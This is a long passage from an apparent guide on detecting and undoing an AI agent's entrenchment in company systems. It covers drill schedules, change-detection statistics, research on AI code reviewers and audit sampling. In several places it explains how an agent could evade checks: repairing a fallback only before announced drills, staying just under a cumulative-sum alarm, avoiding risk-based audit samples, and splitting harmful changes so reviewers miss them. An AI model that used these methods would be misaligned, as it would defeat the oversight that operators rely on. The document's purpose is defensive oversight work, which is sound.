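Of the 68 extra hours, only the three lost to the file format clearly come from entrenchment. The two lost to the missing intervals are debatable, and nearly all the rest come from lost practice, which is an effect of ordinary integration. This split is rough because the causes overlap. A trained planner might have noticed the missing intervals within minutes, and ranking the transformers may be slow partly because only the agent has notes on why certain ones come first. Staff could get a better estimate by reversing the agent's changes and repeating the drill.

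### Why a rising recovery time is a warning

Suppose instead that the distributor had run the same drill every three months from the start. The planners take 8 hours the first time, 10 hours in month 3 and 13 hours in month 6. All three drills finish within the 16-hour limit, so a pass/fail record would show no problem. But the time has grown by at least 25% between drills, and at that rate the next one would exceed the limit.

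A fallback can decay while its drills keep succeeding, because people work around small faults. They retype a file that won't open, or ask the one colleague who remembers the old system. Each workaround takes time and may not be available in an emergency. Regular drills should make staff faster, so if the drills start taking longer, the procedure is getting worse faster than staff are improving.

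Three drills are too few to establish a trend with much confidence, especially if different people took part. The job may also have grown, so the distributor should divide the time by the number of transformers scheduled. Times for individual steps are more informative than the total. If opening files took ten minutes in month 3 and two hours in month 6, staff know which changes to examine.

### How often to test

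Engineers face a similar problem with safety equipment such as fire detectors, which can fail without anyone noticing until a test or an emergency. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, and staff test the equipment at intervals of τ and repair it immediately, then:

average unavailability ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

Unavailability is the share of the time that the equipment doesn't work. The interval is halved because a failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. For long intervals, this approximation is too high because it counts further failures of equipment that is already broken. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, also give an exact formula, which for a single piece of equipment is:

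average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ)

Suppose that a fallback develops a hidden fault 0.4 times a year, or twice in five years.

| Time between tests | Approximate unavailability | Exact unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 5% | 4.8% |
| 1 year | 20% | 17.6% |
| 15 months | 25% | 21.3% |
| 3 years | 60% | 41.8% |

With yearly tests, the fallback would be out of order about 18 per cent of the time, compared with under 2 per cent for monthly tests. But a company will rarely know precisely how often its fallback fails. Two failures in five years are consistent with any true rate from about 0.05 to 1.4 a year. The rate may also rise after the company deploys an agent that edits settings every day.

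Operators can also test fallback procedures after a system changes instead of on a fixed schedule. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. Restarting a grid requires black-start units, which are generators that can start without outside electricity. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of these failed during the restoration, and Power Peak Digest also mentions unsuccessful first attempts. Operators did not fully restore the Spanish transmission system until 04:00 the next day, more than 15 hours after the blackout began. In its summary of the investigators' final report, Digital Substation calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to voltage control or protection systems.

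The distributor couldn't run a full drill after every change its agent makes, but it could run a partial test, which finds only some faults. Staff might open the latest files in the fallback software, check the names in the procedure and restore one table from backup. If they did this every month and found half of all faults, and also ran a full drill once a year, average unavailability would be about 10 per cent by the exact formula for partial tests, down from 18 per cent with the yearly drill alone.

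Brissaud and colleagues studied partial tests on a set of six oxygen sensors that needed only two to work. They estimated that visual inspections and electronic checks found 42 per cent of failures. Adding these checks every three months between yearly full tests cut the average unavailability from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A company with only one fallback should expect a smaller improvement, because having six sensors made each repair more valuable. Partial tests of files and backups don't show whether staff are out of practice, so they can't replace the full drill.

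### When an agent can anticipate the drill

The formula assumes that failures are independent of the test dates. An agent that knows the dates can break this assumption. If it is told to make sure the yearly drill goes well, it might repair the fallback the week before and neglect it for the rest of the year. Every drill would succeed, although the fallback might work for only one week in 52.

Unannounced drills avoid this problem because they sample the fallback as it normally is. If the fallback is out of order for a share u of the time, and n drills take place at moments unrelated to its condition, then:

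chance of finding it broken at least once = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If a fallback is broken half the time, four unannounced drills have a 94 per cent chance of finding it broken at least once. Comparing unannounced drills with announced ones can also show whether somebody or something is preparing for the announced ones, as when planners take 9 hours if they know the date and 15 if they don't. Staff should then look at what changed shortly before the announced drills, though the planners may simply have reread the procedure.

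Random dates are slightly worse at finding ordinary faults, because they leave some long gaps. At 0.4 failures a year, drills on completely random dates that average one a month leave the fallback unavailable 3.2 per cent of the time, twice as much as evenly spaced drills. Choosing a random day within each month reduces this to 1.9 per cent. However, once a month's drill is over, an agent could predict that there won't be another until the next month, so the company should occasionally add an extra drill.

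Keeping the test date secret takes more than leaving it off the calendar. An agent that can read staff rotas may notice that two extra planners are working that day. The organisers should use people who are already on shift, and keep their plans on paper or on a system the agent can't read. The shift manager still has to know in advance, for safety, but the organisers can telephone them.

Real outages serve as unannounced drills that require no extra planning. When the agent or its supplier fails, staff can time the recovery and trace what went wrong.

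### What the law requires

The most demanding rules on leaving a software supplier apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, available on EUR-Lex, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must let them leave without disrupting their business or reducing the quality of service. Firms must test these plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically, but the act sets no schedule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) adds that the firm's policy must require a documented and tested exit plan for each such contract. According to the text reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, the plan must be realistic and feasible, and take account of persistent interruptions and the unexpected end of the contract.

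Firms must also test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at the smallest firms, these tests must include switching to backup facilities. A firm that restores backups using its own systems must use equipment separate from the original. A supplementary technical standard, also on EUR-Lex, requires the tests to challenge the plan's assumptions and to establish whether staff can respond adequately, whether critical functions can run on the backup for long enough, and whether normal service can resume. Firms must report any deficiencies to their management body.

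For the North American grid, NERC's *CIP-009-7* requires companies to test recovery plans for their more important control systems at least every 15 months. They must also test a sample of the information they would use for recovery, to check that it is usable and compatible with the current configuration. That check might have caught GitLab's empty backups. Companies must run an operational exercise every 36 months for the systems with the greatest potential impact, in an environment that represents the live one. FERC approved a corrected version, CIP-009-7.1, in the same order as the configuration standard CIP-010-5. Both become compulsory in 2028, and neither would cover most of the distributor's systems.

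A company can meet the 15-month requirement with a paper drill, in which people talk through the plan. This may reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but it won't reveal that a file won't open. An operational exercise would reveal the faulty file, but the fault could go unnoticed for three years before one is held.

Unlike a removal drill, a recovery test that restores everything from backup also restores the agent, so it succeeds even if nobody could manage without the agent. The EU's exit plans are closer to removal drills because they assume the supplier has gone. But an agent that a bank built and runs itself has no outside supplier, so the exit rules may not apply to it.

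### The cost and risk of drills

Brissaud and colleagues list several reasons why operators avoid full tests of safety equipment. Such tests are expensive and often stop production, and some devices can't be fully tested without damage. Only a test under real conditions can be considered complete, but in many cases it may create more danger than it prevents, as with fire or toxic gas detectors.

For an office function, the company can compare the costs in staff hours. Suppose that a full drill of inspection scheduling takes 40 hours of staff time, that the distributor needs the fallback once every two years, and that finding it broken would cost 1,000 hours. Moving from yearly to quarterly drills reduces unavailability by 12.8 percentage points:

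hours saved a year = 0.5 × 0.128 × 1,000 = 64

The three extra drills would take 120 hours, so they aren't worthwhile on these figures. Monthly partial tests of one hour each would save about 37 hours a year and take at most 12. The distributor should probably combine the monthly tests with one yearly drill, unless recovery times start rising or it has reason to suspect the agent.

Testing is riskier for fault dispatch, where a delay could leave a live cable on the ground. Staff can limit the danger by running the manual procedure at a single depot on a calm day, while a supervisor keeps the agent's work orders ready in case the dispatcher falls behind. This test measures how fast people can work by hand, but it may not reveal hidden dependencies, because the agent is still running. Staff can look for those on a copy of the system.

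A test on a calm day is also weak evidence of how well the fallback would work in a storm, when the company would need it most. Dispatchers can practise with recorded faults from a past storm without putting customers at risk. They will probably still do better in the exercise than in a real storm, so the company should allow for a longer recovery time than it measures.

Managers may decide that even a limited drill is too dangerous, and they could be right, since it would create a risk now to prepare for an emergency that might never happen. But removing the agent in a real emergency would be more dangerous, because nobody would have chosen the day or arranged extra help. A company that can't run the drill safely should treat the fallback as unproven and avoid giving the agent more functions until it can test the fallback another way.

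## Catching entrenchment built from changes that each pass review

A reviewer asks whether one proposed change is acceptable. Entrenchment is a property of the system that results from many changes, so an agent can become very hard to remove without anyone approving a bad one. Suppose a company looks closely at any change that would raise removal cost by more than 5 per cent, and its agent makes 40 changes that each raise it by 2 per cent. None of them reaches the limit, but if the increases compound, the total is:

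1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2 times the original removal cost

If each change instead adds the same fixed amount, the total is 1.8 times the original. Compounding is realistic when the changes interact, for example when one missing file makes the next fault slower to find.

### Five harmless changes to the work orders

Suppose the electricity distributor now has an engineer approve every change its agent proposes. Over eight months, the agent proposes five changes that affect the work-order program, which fault dispatch depends on.

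| Month | Change | Reason given | Time to get the program working without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Orders come from the agent, with the planning database as a backup source | The agent has newer crew locations | Under a minute |
| 3 | The weekly test of the backup source stops | It prints duplicate orders | Under a minute |
| 5 | The program loses its link to the planning database | Nothing has used the link for two months | 1 hour |
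| 6 | The account that the link used is deleted | Nothing uses the account | 4 hours |
| 8 | The manual loses its page about the link | The link no longer exists | 2 working days |

Every reason is true, and a credential review would probably recommend deleting an unused account. But each change helps create the reason for a later one. The link fell out of use because the agent had replaced it and the weekly test had stopped, and the account was unused because the link had gone. An engineer who looks only at the system's state in month 6 has no grounds to refuse that month's request. The loss becomes obvious only to someone who compares the system in month 8 with the system before month 2.

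The sequence doesn't show that the agent planned any of this, because an agent that just tends to tidy up could produce the same five requests.

### How well AI reviewers detect divided attacks

Many companies use AI to review proposed changes, partly because agents now write more code than people can read. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested whether these reviewers notice harm that somebody has spread over several pull requests.

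Wang and colleagues had an AI agent write a complete malicious change to one of ten real software projects, along with a program that proved the resulting security flaw could be exploited. The agent then divided the change into parts that a developer might plausibly submit separately. The researchers kept an attack only if the software passed its tests after each part and the flaw appeared when all the parts were in place but not if any were missing. Two people also checked that each attack was plausible. This produced 208 attacks, nearly all with two or three parts.

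The reviewers saw every attack in four forms. The table gives the percentage that each one detected.

| Form of the attack | DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack in one request | 42 | 56 | 67 | 79 | 64 | 61 |
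| One part per request | 47 | 60 | 71 | 79 | 65 | 62 |
| One part per request, among 16 genuine requests | 34 | 55 | 65 | 66 | 59 | 56 |
| Each part combined with a genuine change | 29 | 46 | 58 | 69 | 54 | 51 |

Dividing an attack into parts left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five points, perhaps because each part got its own review and one correct finding was enough. Mixing the parts with genuine work lowered detection. It fell by 5 to 13 points when genuine requests came between the parts, and by 10 to 18 points when each part shared a request with a genuine change and one description covered both.

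Detection fell most when the reviewers had to read all the requests together. The three reviewers running Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks when they read the requests one at a time, but only 16 to 22 per cent when they read the same requests in a single batch that included 24 genuine ones. So a company can't solve the problem just by giving an AI reviewer a year of changes and asking whether anything is wrong.

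Stronger models and better software around the model both improved detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 55 per cent of the attacks placed among 16 genuine requests when it ran in OpenCodeReview, and 65 per cent when it ran in Claude Code. Letting reviewers look up the project's history raised the detection rate by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Sometimes a reviewer found the lines responsible but didn't recognize them as an attack. In one case, two changes to a "trust this browser" feature let a stolen cookie keep working after the user had reset their password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but mistook them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience.

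Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not report how often the reviewers raised false alarms. The models they tested are also well behind the best now available. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), which puts each malicious change in a single request, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70 per cent or more of these changes, whatever the accompanying description said. Newer models would probably improve on the figures in the table. These attacks each break a security rule that a reviewer can recognise, but entrenchment may be harder for the models to spot because removing an unused link breaks no rule.

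### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known human precedent is the attack on XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes a contributor using the name Jia Tan, whose first patch, in October 2021, was harmless. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer who maintained the project to hand over some control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

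Przymus and Durieux (2025) found in *Wolves in the Repository* that only eight of the contributor's commits (recorded changes) were malicious. Most of the other work was documentation and translation. They concluded that such a record is very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic, honest contributor's.

Jia Tan also became hard to remove. Over about two years, the contributor took over most of the project's releases, announcements and user support, created its GitHub organisation, and moved its website to pages Jia Tan controlled. A new form for reporting problems listed Jia Tan's email address instead of the original maintainer's. Each step saved the maintainer some work, but together they made Jia Tan the person most likely to hear about the fault that Jia Tan had put in XZ Utils.

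Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ backdoor by measuring a system's behavior and finding it abnormal, after nobody had found it by reviewing changes. He was running small performance tests when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*). His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor installed and 0.3 seconds without it.

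Reading every commit would not have been enough, because part of the backdoor was only in the packages that users downloaded, not in the project's public code. Comparing the two would have revealed an extra file, but such packages normally contain a few extra files.

The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux before Freund's warning. Afterwards, according to Przymus and Durieux, the original maintainer had to review almost three years of commits.

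### Reviewing the accumulated difference

In an accumulated-difference review, staff compare the current system with its state on a date they trust, rather than with its state before the latest change. The date of the last successful removal drill is a good choice.

Medical regulators have used this idea for years. In older guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers make a number of changes to a device without a new submission, but told them to compare the device each time with the last version it had cleared, so that small changes couldn't add up unnoticed. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a summary of later guidance by the law firm AGG, manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

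The comparison works only if the trusted date stays fixed. Suppose an agent makes ten changes a quarter, each raising removal cost by 2 per cent, and the company investigates any rise above 25 per cent. If staff always compare with the previous quarter, they find a rise of 22 per cent each time and never investigate. If they compare with a fixed date, the twelfth change takes the total rise past 25 per cent. Staff should move the date forward only after confirming in a drill that they can still manage without the agent at about the original cost.

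At 30 changes a week, the distributor's agent makes about 1,560 a year. Reading them all in one batch would recreate the conditions in which the AI reviewers did worst. Comparing the system's state on two dates leaves less to read, because changes that were later reversed don't appear. Staff can then use the dependency map to group the remaining differences by critical function and review one function at a time.

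For fault dispatch, the reviewer could ask what the company has lost since the trusted date that helped it issue work orders without the agent. The answer is a link, an account, a weekly test and a page of the manual, and most engineers would see the problem at once. An AI reviewer should also do better with this narrow question than with a year of mixed changes, but nobody seems to have tested that.

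### Linking related changes and limiting the total

Staff can see related changes together when they review a new request, without waiting for a periodic review. When the agent asks to delete the account in month 6, the approval software could show the engineer the agent's three earlier requests that affected work orders. The software should treat all of the agent's instances, sub-agents and automated tools as one author. Otherwise, a change that the deployment tool applies would look unrelated to the agent's other changes.

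Grouping changes by author would not have been enough for XZ Utils, because the backdoor relied on a feature that another account, Hans Jansen, had contributed in June 2023. It is unclear whether that contribution was part of the attack. Grouping changes by the function they affect would have put the feature next to Jia Tan's changes. Software for spotting this kind of contributor is at an early stage. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tried to automate the search for similar behaviour in other projects.

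The company can also limit how long a task may take without the agent. If the limit for inspection scheduling is 16 hours, each change request that affects scheduling should include an estimate of the time it would add. Once the estimated total reaches the limit, engineers approve no more such changes until somebody repairs part of the fallback.

Someone other than the agent should make the estimates, and even then small errors will accumulate. If 40 changes each add 2 per cent but the estimates put each at 1 per cent, the records will show a total rise of 49 per cent when the true rise is 121 per cent. After every drill, staff should replace the estimated total with the time they measured.

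### The cumulative-sum test

Full drills are too expensive to run every week, but the distributor can time a small part of the job. Suppose a planner schedules a few transformers by hand each week from the current files. On the trusted date, this takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A simple alarm would go off when a single reading reaches 90 minutes, three standard deviations above the average. If the time rose slowly, this alarm would usually miss the rise for months.

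The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page devised, adds up small excesses from one reading to the next:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μ) ÷ σ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and staff usually set it to half the rise they want to catch, measured in standard deviations. The sum C starts at zero and can't fall below it. An alarm goes off when C exceeds the threshold h.

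In the following run, the agent makes one change a week, and each change adds 2 per cent to the true average time. The readings also vary at random. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

| Week | Reading (minutes) | Standard deviations from 60 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 52 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 69 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 74 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
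| 6 | 63 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 80 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 61 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 75 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 79 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 73 | 1.3 | 5.4 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in week 11, when the true average has risen by 24 per cent. By then, no single reading has come near 90 minutes, and the average wouldn't reach that until week 21. Without an alarm, the time would more than double by week 40.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares how quickly the two kinds of alarm detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. The cumulative-sum test with these settings takes about 10 readings on average, and the single-reading alarm takes about 44. The cumulative-sum test also raises fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. Those figures are for tests that also detect falls, so the distributor, which cares only about rises, would get half as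 many false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches a rise sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. With a threshold of 2, the test caught the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have caught it faster but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

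For the distributor's weekly test, the trade-off is roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms, one function | The same, for 12 functions | Average time to catch a lasting 10-minute rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 6 years | 6 months | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 18 months | 10 weeks |
| 6 | 49 years | 4 years | 12 weeks |

Each extra point on the threshold delays detection by only two weeks and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Reliance on an agent usually builds up over months, so a company testing all 12 functions should probably choose a threshold of 5 or 6. Testing all 12 weekly, at an hour per test, would take about 620 hours a year, so the distributor might test only its most important functions that often.

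*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for monitoring many series of readings at once, gives the general limit on how fast any such test can be:

shortest average delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ I

Here γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, and I measures how much the readings differ before and after the change. The formula is accurate when false alarms are rare. For a rise of d standard deviations, I equals d² ÷ 2, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to catch. The textbook's figures fit this well, with the test needing about 38 readings to catch a rise of half a standard deviation.

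An agent that knew the settings could take advantage of this. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary that knows how rarely the test may raise a false alarm and keeps its effect small enough to match. The detection delay then grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, which makes the test nearly useless. But the effect has to be tiny. Applied roughly to the distributor's test, their result suggests that an agent could stay hidden for about eight years if it added less than half a minute to the hour, which staff could tolerate. Recalculating the normal average every few months would be dangerous, because the agent could then add another half-minute each time.

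A planner who does the same exercise every week will get faster with practice, which could hide a real rise, so several planners should take turns.

### Honest work that sets off the alarm

The main objection to cumulative alarms is that honest development also makes a company more reliant on an agent. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents running 15 models write programs and then extend their own code through several rounds of new requirements. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in a few very complicated functions, rose in 77 per cent of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects, whose code also deteriorated less often and more slowly. Asking the agents to write cleaner code made it better at first but didn't slow its decline.

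These tasks gave agents no reason to make themselves hard to replace, but their code still became harder for someone else to take over with each round. An alarm based on how hard an agent is to remove would therefore go off for many agents that merely write untidy code, perhaps most.

One response is to measure how fast fallbacks are slowing down in comparable services that the agent doesn't touch, and count only the slowdown beyond that rate against the agent. At the distributor, five critical functions still don't use the agent after a year. If their fallbacks are getting slower at the same rate, the cause is probably staff turnover or a new supplier. Other agents make a poor comparison because they may be causing the same problem. If most agents add 2 per cent a week to fallback times, a test that treats this as normal will never flag an agent that does the same.

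The objection is a strong reason not to treat the alarm as an accusation. It is a much weaker reason to go without the alarm, because the company has to repair a failing fallback whatever the cause.

### What to do after an alarm

A cumulative alarm is good evidence that a job has become harder to do without the agent, by more than chance would explain. It also gives a rough size and date. The textbook's formula for estimating the new average is:

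new average ≈ μ + kσ + σC ÷ N

N is the number of readings since the sum was last at zero. In the run above, N was 8 and C was 5.4, so the estimate is 60 + 5 + 6.75, or about 72 minutes. The true figure had reached about 75. Staff should search further back than the test indicates. The sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the changes began in week 4, but the agent had been making them since week 1.

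The alarm can't show who caused the rise or whether the agent's task required it. Staff can investigate the cause by reversing changes on a copy of the system and timing the job again. They will often have to reverse several together. With the distributor's work orders, restoring either the link to the planning database or its account achieves nothing unless the other is restored too, so an engineer who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In *PRWeaver*, by contrast, undoing any one part was enough to stop an attack, because every part was necessary.

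Once staff know which changes made the agent harder to replace, they can check whether its task needed them, though they may never know whether the agent intended that effect. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting of software companies, describes how hard it is to tell a malicious commit from a mistake. Some participants no longer tried to judge contributors' motives and treated every commit as potentially malicious. For an agent that edits settings every day, the equivalent would be to require approval for any change that removes an alternative to the agent, however good the reason.

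## Independent audits of systems that agents run

An engineer who approved an agent's changes one at a time can easily miss their combined effect, and may be reluctant to look for it. Independent auditors, who neither run the agent nor work for anyone who does, examine the whole system, perhaps once a year. They gather evidence from sources the agent can't edit and ask the supposed owner of each component to explain it. Continuous monitoring reacts much faster, but it covers only what somebody has connected to it.

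Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that a technical flag meant for internal use had switched off the filters against biological-weapons content on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The flag also switched off the logging of the filters' alerts, so the monitoring system received none. The gap lasted 11 months and covered about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 review them all, and staff who checked the suspicious ones by hand found no clearly malicious use. No agent caused the gap, but anyone who checked for filter alerts during those months would have found none.

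### The order of work

The order matters because early mistakes can destroy evidence. An audit of the electricity distributor could go like this:

1. Fix the scope in writing, including the critical functions, the systems, the period and anything the auditors won't be able to see.
2. Preserve the records before many people know about the audit. This means copying logs, settings, disks and the agent's memory to storage the agent can't reach, and suspending automatic deletion.
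3. List the components from outside sources, such as credential issuers, invoices and the cloud provider's log.
4. Choose which items to check, but only once the copies exist, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen ones first.
5. Interview the owners separately, before showing them the records.
6. Write down the possible explanations for each odd finding and what evidence each would leave, then look for that evidence.
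7. Report to someone who doesn't run the agent, and include whatever the auditors couldn't check.

An outsider's request for complete records can be useful even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic found a fourth break-in while gathering material for METR.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the hardest to slant, since people wrote them before they knew an outsider would read them. Interviews are better for learning what nobody wrote down. METR has since proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An engineer may be more willing to admit approving something without reading it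 if their manager isn't present.

At the distributor, the auditors pick a key that passes every automatic check. It has a stated purpose and a creation record, and a program used it last week. The register names an engineer as its owner, but the engineer doesn't recognise it.

| Possible explanation | Evidence it should leave | What the auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer forgot about the key | A message or request from the engineer when it was created | None, and the engineer was on leave that week |
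| A former colleague used the engineer's name | A program by the colleague that uses the key | None |
| The agent requested the key and named the engineer as owner | The agent's request form, and use of the key from the agent's server | Both |

The leave calendar and the database's log settle the matter because the agent can't edit either of them. They don't show why the agent named the engineer. It may have copied the name from an older key, so the auditors should check what it entered in that field on its other requests.

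### How many credentials to check

A computer can compare all 1,200 of the distributor's credentials with the register overnight. It can't sit down with each owner and ask to see the program that uses the key, so auditors do that for a sample. If 6 of the 1,200 are illegitimate and the auditors check a random 120, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1,080/1,200 × 1,079/1,199 × 1,078/1,198 × 1,077/1,197 × 1,076/1,196 × 1,075/1,195) ≈ 0.47

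Each fraction is the chance that one more illegitimate key falls among the 1,080 that the auditors leave out. At 20 minutes a key, the choice looks like this:

| Credentials checked | Staff time | Chance of seeing at least one, if 6 are illegitimate | Chance of seeing it, if only 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 hours | 47% | 10% |
| 240 | 80 hours | 74% | 20% |
| 471 | 157 hours | 95% | 39% |
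| 600 | 200 hours | 98% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 400 hours | 100% | 100% |

The auditors also have to recognise an illegitimate key when they see one. If they recognise one 80 per cent of the time, the 47 per cent falls to about 39 per cent.

A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. Even if the company had 28 illegitimate keys, a sample of 120 would miss all of them about one time in 20. If there were six, a sample that contained one would be very unlikely to contain the rest, since the chance of drawing all six is roughly one in a million. After finding one, the auditors should stop sampling and trace everything connected with it.

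Repeating the audit helps if the keys stay in place. Four quarterly audits, each of a new random sample of 120 keys, have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the six within a year. A single audit of 480 keys takes the same amount of work and has a 95 per cent chance, but the quarterly audits may find the problem months earlier.

### Checking the riskiest items first

Risk-based sampling puts most of the checks on items that could do the most harm or are most likely to be wrong. The distributor might single out keys that can create other keys, or that can change a critical function and never expire. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 keys fit this description. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 120 checks.

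| Plan | Chance of seeing at least one, if all 6 are in the high-risk group | Chance if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at random from the whole company | 47% | 47% |
| All 100 high-risk keys and 20 others | 100% | 10% |
| 60 high-risk keys and 60 others | Over 99% | 29% |

The second plan is the best of the three if illegitimate keys tend to be high-risk and the worst if they don't, and an agent that knows the rule can make sure they aren't. The third plan is almost as good in the first case and nearly triples the chance of finding an illegitimate key in the second, so it is probably better for a company that suspects its agent.

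The rule for choosing high-risk keys is also more robust if it depends on what a key can do rather than on its name or listed owner, which are only labels. To avoid the high-risk group, an agent would at least have to settle for a key that can't change anything or create other keys, which is less useful for staying in a system. The auditors should keep the exact rule, and the random numbers used to pick the rest of the sample, where the agent can't read them.

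### AI agents as investigators

If checking a key took two minutes instead of 20, auditors could check all 1,200 in a week. Companies will therefore want AI agents to do much of the work. The most relevant test is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked ten cloud machines they had set up for the test and saved a copy of each disk. They gave the copies, along with an ordinary security product's reports, to 23 models, all running in the same agent software. Each model had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the actions in these attacks had triggered an alert, and the rest had left only altered files and settings.

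Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten machines. At each one, an agent could earn three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and two for its repair plan. The table shows the percentage of available points earned in each category.

| Category | Detection, average of 23 models | Detection, best model | Detection, conventional scanner | Repair plan, average |
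|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, processes and connections | 75.4 | 88.4 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Persistence | 58.8 | 79.0 | 2.1 | 36.7 |
| Insecure settings | 69.1 | 84.2 | 20.7 | 55.3 |
| Software vulnerabilities | 63.3 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Quality of the investigation | 59.9 | 75.5 | – | 31.8 |

Persistence was the hardest category to detect, though only slightly harder than carrying out a good investigation. A malicious process tends to set off an alert that an agent can follow, but a scheduled job or altered start-up file may go unnoticed until somebody checks every place where one could be, which the agents seldom did. They still far outperformed the scanner, which looks for known patterns.

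Every model was worse at planning repairs than at investigating. Agents typically deleted the obvious malicious file but didn't replace the stolen passwords or check that the repair had worked. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest overall, refused to work on one of them, much as commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. A company that plans to rely on a model for this should find out in advance whether it will do the work.

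Much of the weakness seems to come from a lack of method. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a written routine based on how professional responders work, its detection score for persistence rose from 68 to 88 per cent, and its repair score from 49 to 75. But with the routine, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, probably because it stopped looking once it finished the routine. Human auditors can also stop looking when they finish a checklist.

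An agent can find a problem and still lose points for explaining it badly, so these scores don't measure detection rates. They also provide little information about false alarms. The best models now available are newer than those tested and would probably do better. But in the tested attacks, outsiders installed malicious software, whereas an agent that entrenches itself may leave only ordinary settings that happen to make it necessary. Measuring how often audits catch such settings requires planting them deliberately.

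### When the auditor is related to the agent

A company that rents its agent's model may use the same model, or another from the same supplier, to audit the agent. Even without favouritism, two related models are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose one reviewer misses 40 per cent of hidden changes. If a second reviewer also misses 40 per cent, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, together they miss 16 per cent. If the second is a closely related model and misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, together they miss 32 per cent, so the second review adds little.

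Favouritism is the more serious worry, but there is little evidence of it. In *SecRespond*, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the agents' reports, and none gave noticeably higher marks to its own family. Their marks also agreed closely with a human expert's. However, they graded against a list of correct answers, which leaves little room for bias, and an auditor of a live system would not have such a list.

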